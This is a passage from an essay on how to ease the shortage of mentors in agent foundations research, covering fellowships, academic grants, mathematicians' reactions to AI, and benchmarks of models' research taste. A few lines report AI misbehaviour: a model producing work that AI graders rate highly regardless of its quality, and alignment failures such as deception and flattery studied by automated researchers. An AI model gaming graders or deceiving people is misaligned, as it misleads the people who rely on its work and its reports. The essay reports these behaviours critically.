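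Staff, personal contacts and research managers could together support several cohorts without adding senior theorists. Fellows also do not need to study agents. In *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety*, Ogar (2026) describes the mentors as established researchers with a record of connecting deep mathematics with experimental machine learning, which is a different background from agent foundations. An AI-written summary on Effective Altruism's opportunities board lists simplicity, causality, abstractions, computational mechanics and the geometry of neural networks as example topics. All five correspond to topics the residency had marked as more developed.

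Iliad's rapid growth has caused problems. Its director of education admits that the organisation decided what summer fellows should produce only after their programme had begun, and that it has its three-month fellows teach on the Intensive because it is short of staff. Teaching is good practice for future mentors, but it leaves these fellows less time to find a research problem in an unfamiliar field.

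### A professor who changed fields

Yevgeny Liokumovich's project at the PIBBSS summer fellowship is an example of what a mathematician can contribute soon after entering alignment research. He was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto when he joined the fellowship in 2024. He worked on singular learning theory, which studies statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions.

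The theory's central quantity is the free energy, which measures how badly a model explains some data when you average over all its parameter settings. The statistician Sumio Watanabe showed that for n data points it is approximately

F(n) ≈ n·L + λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n + terms that stop growing

Here L is the error per data point at the best setting, and the next two terms penalize the model's complexity. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller.

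Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying the input by a·b, and the correct answer is always zero apart from noise. The model has two parameters, so the ordinary formula gives λ = 1 and, for 1,000 data points, a penalty of 6.9. But any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is equally good. These settings form two crossing lines, and at the crossing λ is 1/2 and m is 2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.5. The terms that stop growing may be as large as everything else in the penalty, so we can no longer safely ignore them.

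Liokumovich derived such terms, according to PIBBSS's retrospective on the 2024 fellowship. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to spread one's initial belief over a model's parameters, to singular models. The usual version gives more weight to settings that data can easily tell apart from their neighbours in every direction. In the a·b model, there is always a direction that leaves the product unchanged, so the usual version gives every setting zero weight.

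Someone good at this kind of mathematics can do it without first deciding what an agent is. The results are useful for developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. PIBBSS thought Liokumovich might never have moved into the area without the fellowship, and said he might supervise doctoral students in AI safety.

Two years later, Liokumovich is teaching the Fields Institute's graduate course on mathematics for AI safety. If other professors moved this quickly, academics would start teaching others well before the five years assumed for mentees in the earlier example. However, teaching a survey course is easier than supervising research in all the subjects it covers. Liokumovich's research equips him to supervise work on singular learning theory, but a student looking for a better definition of a goal would still need help from someone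 else.

He was also one of twelve fellows that summer, and the only one PIBBSS identifies as a professor. PIBBSS chose him as one of six highlights in a retrospective that also discussed raising money for the next round. His case shows that the route exists, but not how often it works.

According to the same retrospective, fellows were more senior on average than in 2023, and PIBBSS credits this with more complete research. Six of the eight mentors who rated their fellows' results gave at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. Most considered mentoring more useful than their typical work. If experienced fellows are more rewarding to supervise, busy theorists may be more willing to supervise them than to supervise undergraduates.

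Singular learning theory also has much more money than agent foundations. Timaeus, a research group that applies the theory to AI safety, started with grants of $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution and won a grant of $160 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). A mathematician who moves into singular learning theory will find colleagues and employers, which agent foundations largely lacks. Retrained mathematicians may therefore ease the shortage of mentors in other kinds of theory long before they ease it in agent foundations.

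### Paying theorists where they already work

An academic can become a mentor without leaving their university. UK AISI's Alignment Project pays academics to work on alignment in their own departments. The fund had grown to £27 million when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the grants. If all of that went to the first 60 projects, each would receive £450,000 on average.

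The Alignment Project's organisers deliberately chose to fund research areas that they think the AI safety community underrates, according to the project's research agenda. One is computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. The organisers compare the opportunity to information theory, which became far more tractable once it had a precise concept of entropy. They suspect that some intuitive ideas about AI security could benefit from a similar definition. Agent foundations researchers also hope to find precise definitions for words like "agent" and "goal".

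The 60 projects have brought in some very experienced researchers. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying which rules and incentives would make AI systems behave well, and what an AI should be built to remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists three more professors: Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi. Professors like these usually have students already, so a single grant could bring in both several new alignment researchers and someone to supervise them.

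UK AISI also used expert advice efficiently. It shortlisted 101 proposals and worked with those applicants on their plans, including how the research was supposed to help with alignment. A senior theorist gives the same help to a fellow who is choosing a problem. These applicants needed it only once, at the start, and could then run their projects without a mentor.

Future funding is less certain. When UK AISI announced the grants, it promised to open another round in summer 2026. The fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who takes on a doctoral student commits to several years of supervision, and without a reliable second grant may prefer to give the student a thesis topic that other funders would support.

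### Familiar tools

Academics from other fields may recast alignment as a problem they already know how to solve. PIBBSS and Iliad almost encouraged this by promising residents research that "builds on your existing research background". An economist, for example, will naturally treat an AI as something with fixed preferences that responds to incentives. This works well for designing rules for AI systems already in use. But much of agent foundations is about whether an advanced AI would have such preferences at all, and a student trained to assume them might never consider that question.

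John Wentworth describes a drift towards tractable problems, yet he also wants recruits who bring tools from other subjects. The same knowledge can help or mislead researchers, depending on whether they will drop a favourite tool when it doesn't fit. A programme could test for this at interview by asking applicants which parts of the alignment problem their methods leave out.

University careers give doctoral students and their supervisors good reason to pursue theorems that referees will recognise as advances, rather than new definitions that may take years to prove useful. The student needs papers to get a job, and the supervisor needs them for the next grant. Even if a funder promises not to judge a project by its publications, a hiring committee may still judge the student by them.

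A doctoral student with three to five years of funding and a tolerant supervisor can try a risky idea, see it fail and start another, which a fellowship of a few months does not allow. Iliad is helping to set up an academic journal where researchers could publish alignment theory that editors elsewhere would find too strange. The journal will need referees who can tell whether a definition is worth having, but few people can do this besides the senior theorists, who are already short of time.

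### What a proof leaves open

The most important objection for supervision is that an expert in proofs may be a poor judge of alignment research. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, illustrates the limits of that expertise. Suppose a claim is true only if there is a first step such that, whatever the objection, there is a good answer, and so on for 20 steps. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible arguments. But if two perfect debaters choose the steps, one defending the claim and the other attacking it, the judge needs to check only the argument they have. If the claim is false, the attacker can always choose objections that lead to an argument showing it is false.

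A complexity theorist can work out exactly which questions a judge with limited time could settle by judging a debate, and would be an excellent supervisor for a student who wanted to extend the result. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. Complexity theory doesn't cover whether training would produce such debaters or whether people would judge their last step correctly, so the supervisor might never have had a reason to think about these questions.

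One answer is to give a newcomer two supervisors. PrincInt and the Fields Institute advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in mathematics for AI safety, with mentors from both fields. The research was to be on interpretability, but the arrangement should suit agent foundations too. The theorist described earlier, who has eight hours a week for supervision, can take two fellows at three hours each. If a mathematician took over two of those three hours, to check proofs and suggest techniques, the theorist could spend one hour with each of eight fellows. That is probably optimistic, because the two mentors would have to talk to each other and would sometimes disagree. Even so, sharing supervision requires much less of the mathematician than becoming a senior theorist does.

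The mathematician would also learn from the theorist's comments on eight projects. After a few years of this, some mathematicians might be able to supervise alone.

### Mathematicians and the AI companies

AI systems proved many new theorems in 2026, and the public reaction so far has mostly concerned mathematics itself. The results might still push mathematicians towards alignment, since some may have lost a project to AI and others may have become worried about what it will do next.

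Caltech planned a Mathathon starting on 30 October 2026, where participants would try to solve open research problems by prompting language models. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits. In an *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), mathematicians asked the organisers to suspend it. The first four signatories were doctoral students at Caltech, and later ones included Peter Scholze, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn.

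The signatories accused AI companies of racing to announce proofs for the prestige and leaving mathematicians to check and explain the results without pay or credit. They pointed out that mathematicians also share their methods, train students and take care not to beat colleagues to a result at the last moment. They doubted that AI can solve conjectures faster than people, but AI proofs from the following months have made that doubt outdated. Their complaint about training doesn't depend on that doubt, because a student loses a project when AI solves their thesis problem, however good the proof is.

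The letter's signatories take mentoring seriously, and the plan to recruit academics relies on people who do. But the letter also suggests why many might refuse. Its signatories distrust AI companies' influence on research, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, with Anthropic and Microsoft among the other backers. The signatories also warned that taking part in an event closely associated with OpenAI and Anthropic could damage a young mathematician's reputation. A doctoral student offered a place on an alignment project with these sponsors might have the same worry. Recruiters could reply that people who distrust AI companies have more reason to study whether their systems are safe, and independent funding would make this reply more convincing.

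In October the Simons Foundation (2026) started a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The programme, a partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI pledged $5 million of the total, which Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented as a response to anger among mathematicians.

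The programme addresses the complaint about unpaid checking, but in the short run it may compete with alignment for the same people. A mathematician who wants to do something about AI can now be paid to check AI-written mathematics, without learning a new subject. OpenAI's collection of such work held 719 manuscripts in mid-October. If one mathematician needed a week to check each properly, the whole collection would take about 15 years of full-time work.

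Neither the letter nor the Simons programme is evidence that mathematicians are moving into alignment. Iliad's applications come closer to being evidence, since the number of people applying to each Intensive rose tenfold between April and September. But Iliad's director of education put this down mainly to the course's novelty and to outreach, and the Intensive attracts students as well as established researchers. Iliad uses one application form for all its programmes, so it could easily ask applicants whether they hold an academic post, whether they have supervised anyone, and why they applied.

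## Experiments on AI models: how much of a supervisor's work they can do

The AI systems that annoyed the Mathathon's critics might also save mentors some work. A fellow can consult a model at any hour for a few dollars, and if models could do most of what a senior theorist does, the shortage would hardly matter. In 2026 several groups tested models on tasks that supervisors do, but none had a model supervise a theory fellow.

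### Checking proofs and explaining known results

The evidence is strongest for mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the proof only briefly and leaves the details for a later post, but says it came via Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the rival model it announces scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The proofs in a fellow's first project are usually far easier than these.

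Agent foundations researchers have noticed that newer models help more with their work. AFFINE's organisers quote Abram Demski as saying that "Claude 4.8 is over some sort of tipping point for me", because Demski could now keep making progress with it. The organisers thought that Fable, a newer Claude model, was much better still at technical mathematics. These are impressions from people who already have research taste. Demski can tell which of a model's suggestions to drop, but a newcomer may follow one that an experienced theorist would have abandoned and still feel that the work is progressing.

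Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the fellow intended. For example, the world-model theorem concerns agents whose chance of success at each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If a fellow typed 1 + δ by mistake, no agent would fit the definition, because none can do better than the best possible. Every statement about "all such agents" would then be automatically true, so Lean would accept a proof that they all contain world models and also a proof that none of them do.

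A good model would probably notice the wrong sign. It is much less clear that the model would object to a definition that some agents satisfy but has little to do with real AI systems. Fellows most need a senior theorist to catch this kind of mistake.

Models can presumably teach known material too, since they can solve much harder problems than those in textbooks. But they may also repeat errors that are common in print. The mistake about utility functions in Iliad's notes lasted until a reader commented on it. If a model made a similar mistake in a private conversation with a fellow, no one else would see it.

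### Judging research proposals

The most relevant experiment on judgement is a benchmark called TASTE. To build it, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

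The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model gets the pair right if it prefers the higher-scored proposal. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used the scores of researchers from the other discussion pair, who agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, got 60% right, and nearly all the others were close to chance.

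Random guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The pairs are not fully independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues warn that so few pairs make it difficult to compare models.

Models had particular trouble when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which would leave it with only about four right out of the other 18. Models seemed to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When the question was hidden, their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but fellows who ask a model for help often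 have one question and several ways to approach it, and a mentor might tell them that the question itself is the problem.

In the discussion of *TASTE*, some readers thought the comparison was unfair to the models. One pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before giving their final scores and the models had not. An author agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. This reader doubted that either could form a considered opinion that way.

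People were not very good at this either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time. The 77% figure is for pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference. Some disagreements came from misreading, but more arose because researchers had different expectations about whether a technique would work, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Theorists probably disagree at least as much, since their field has no agreed standards of success. This is a reason for fellows to be cautious about one mentor's quick opinion as well as a model's. They may learn more from hearing two mentors argue about a proposal.

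The benchmark's proposals are also all for experimental work rather than theory. Its researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so some of them were closer to being fellows than senior theorists. Someone could build a version for agent foundations, but it would take a lot of senior theorists' time, which is what the field has least of. On the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, the scoring and discussions took ten people about nine hours each, and ten theorists would be most of those available to mentor.

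### Choosing experiments

Results from a second benchmark are much more favourable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

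Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who had the same coding model and the same budget. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem, using the ratio

compute multiplier = (chip hours the expert needed) / (chip hours the model needed)

where both numbers are the hours taken to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

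The transcripts show some weaknesses that would matter in a supervisor. The strongest human experts first measured how much the results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and rarely gave up on an idea partway through unless the code had a bug. A mentor who behaved like this would be poor at spotting dead ends, even if the fellow's final results were good.

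Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so this is better evidence about the problems than about a difference between people and models.

### Why models did well on one and badly on the other

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) divides research taste into a strategic part, choosing which problem to work on, and a tactical part, choosing how to approach it. TasteVal tests only the tactical part because it gives every model and expert the same problem. In TASTE, a good judge also has to consider whether a problem is worth solving.

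| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | The proposals differ in what they would study | The organisers |
| What the model learns as it works | Nothing | A score after each experiment |
| What counts as success | Agreement with a researcher | A measured result |
| Best model | 60%, against 77% for people | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |

The scores that models see during the work probably matter a great deal. A model that makes a poor choice in TasteVal finds out after the next experiment and can try something else, whereas a theory fellow has no score to go by, sometimes for months. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four problems in which models could not see how their work would be scored, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. One would expect a drop, but with only four problems it could be due to chance, and the experts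 had not attempted the harder versions.

The two benchmarks also differ in what they count as a mistake. TasteVal uses results, so a model can score with an idea that every expert would have rejected. The same idea would count as a mistake in TASTE, which relies only on researchers' opinions. Some of the model answers that TASTE counted as wrong may therefore have been better than the ones the researchers preferred.

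*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. It reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This comparison is closer to academic supervision than the other two, although it concerns the scholar's papers, not the scholar's advice to students.

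Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found almost the reverse. They gave models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison measures how well models predict what the field will work on, so matching its broad directions may not mean they can choose good problems. Wentworth thinks most of the alignment field has drifted towards the wrong problems. If he is right, a model that predicted the field perfectly would give bad advice on what to work on.

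### How much time a mentor would save

In the earlier example, each fellow needs three hours of supervision a week, so a theorist with eight hours can take two fellows. If a mathematician took over two of those three hours, the theorist could take eight. Models could have the same effect by explaining known results and checking proofs, leaving the theorist one hour per fellow to judge the direction of the work.

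But fellows with good models also produce more. If a fellow brings g times as many definitions and theorems to each meeting, and the theorist needs g hours to judge them, the number of fellows is

N = 8 / g

rounded down. When fellows produce twice as much, the theorist can take four of them, and when they produce three times as much, only two, the same as before. A mentor could ask fellows to bring only their best idea, but choosing it takes the taste that they came to learn. Altair also struggled to follow just four projects, so eight may be too many even if each takes only an hour.

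Models could help with planning and encouragement, and even a model less capable than the frontier ones could remind a fellow to write down the week's goal. Noticing that a fellow has misunderstood the assignment is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but often failing to work out what the user wanted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Neither source covers mentoring, but both are reasons to keep a research manager.

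Writing references will be the last of a supervisor's tasks that models take over, because employers do not yet know a model's standards as well as they know a trusted colleague's. An employer might instead ask a model to grade an applicant's research, but Mowshowitz found Astra very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. An applicant who used Astra's help could therefore get a high grade for work that suits the grader, whether or not the research is good.

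### The case that the gap will close

Baig and colleagues expect that future models could match researchers on TASTE. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when given longer to think. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, reports that Anthropic compared the next steps that models and researchers proposed in real research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's step in 50% of cases and the later Claude Mythos's step in 60%. On TasteVal, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

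These trends are strongest where a project is already under way. Results on TASTE have not improved in the same way, and some of the models that scored near chance were among the best at other work. One of the benchmark's authors argued in the discussion that models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-verify kind of research carried over easily to others. TasteVal's measure of the quality of the final result, regardless of the time taken, has been doubling only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

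A more radical objection is that automated research will make training newcomers pointless. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, so Chen and colleagues suggest that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. If so, there would be no need to train newcomers to provide that guidance later.

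However, each of those failures already had a benchmark, so someone had decided what to measure before the agents began. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls such work "number-go-up tasks" and argues that automating them would free people to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. Most technical employers MATS interviewed expected a similar shift. In agent foundations, the whole project is often to find a missing definition, and there is no number to raise until someone has found it. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for safety, citing an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people cannot recognise their errors.

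The stronger argument against training new mentors is that they may not be ready in time. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. But a newcomer who starts now and needs five years to become a mentor will be ready in late 2031, after both dates.

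Newcomers could still be useful long before they can mentor. If models soon produce hundreds of theorems about agents, someone will have to decide which theorems to rely on when building an AI, and AFFINE's organisers argue that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you could not do yourself. Harwood went from fellow to co-leader at Dovetail in about a year. A funder who expects superintelligence by 2028 should therefore favour people who could make such judgements within a year or two, such as experienced mathematicians, over undergraduates who would need five years.
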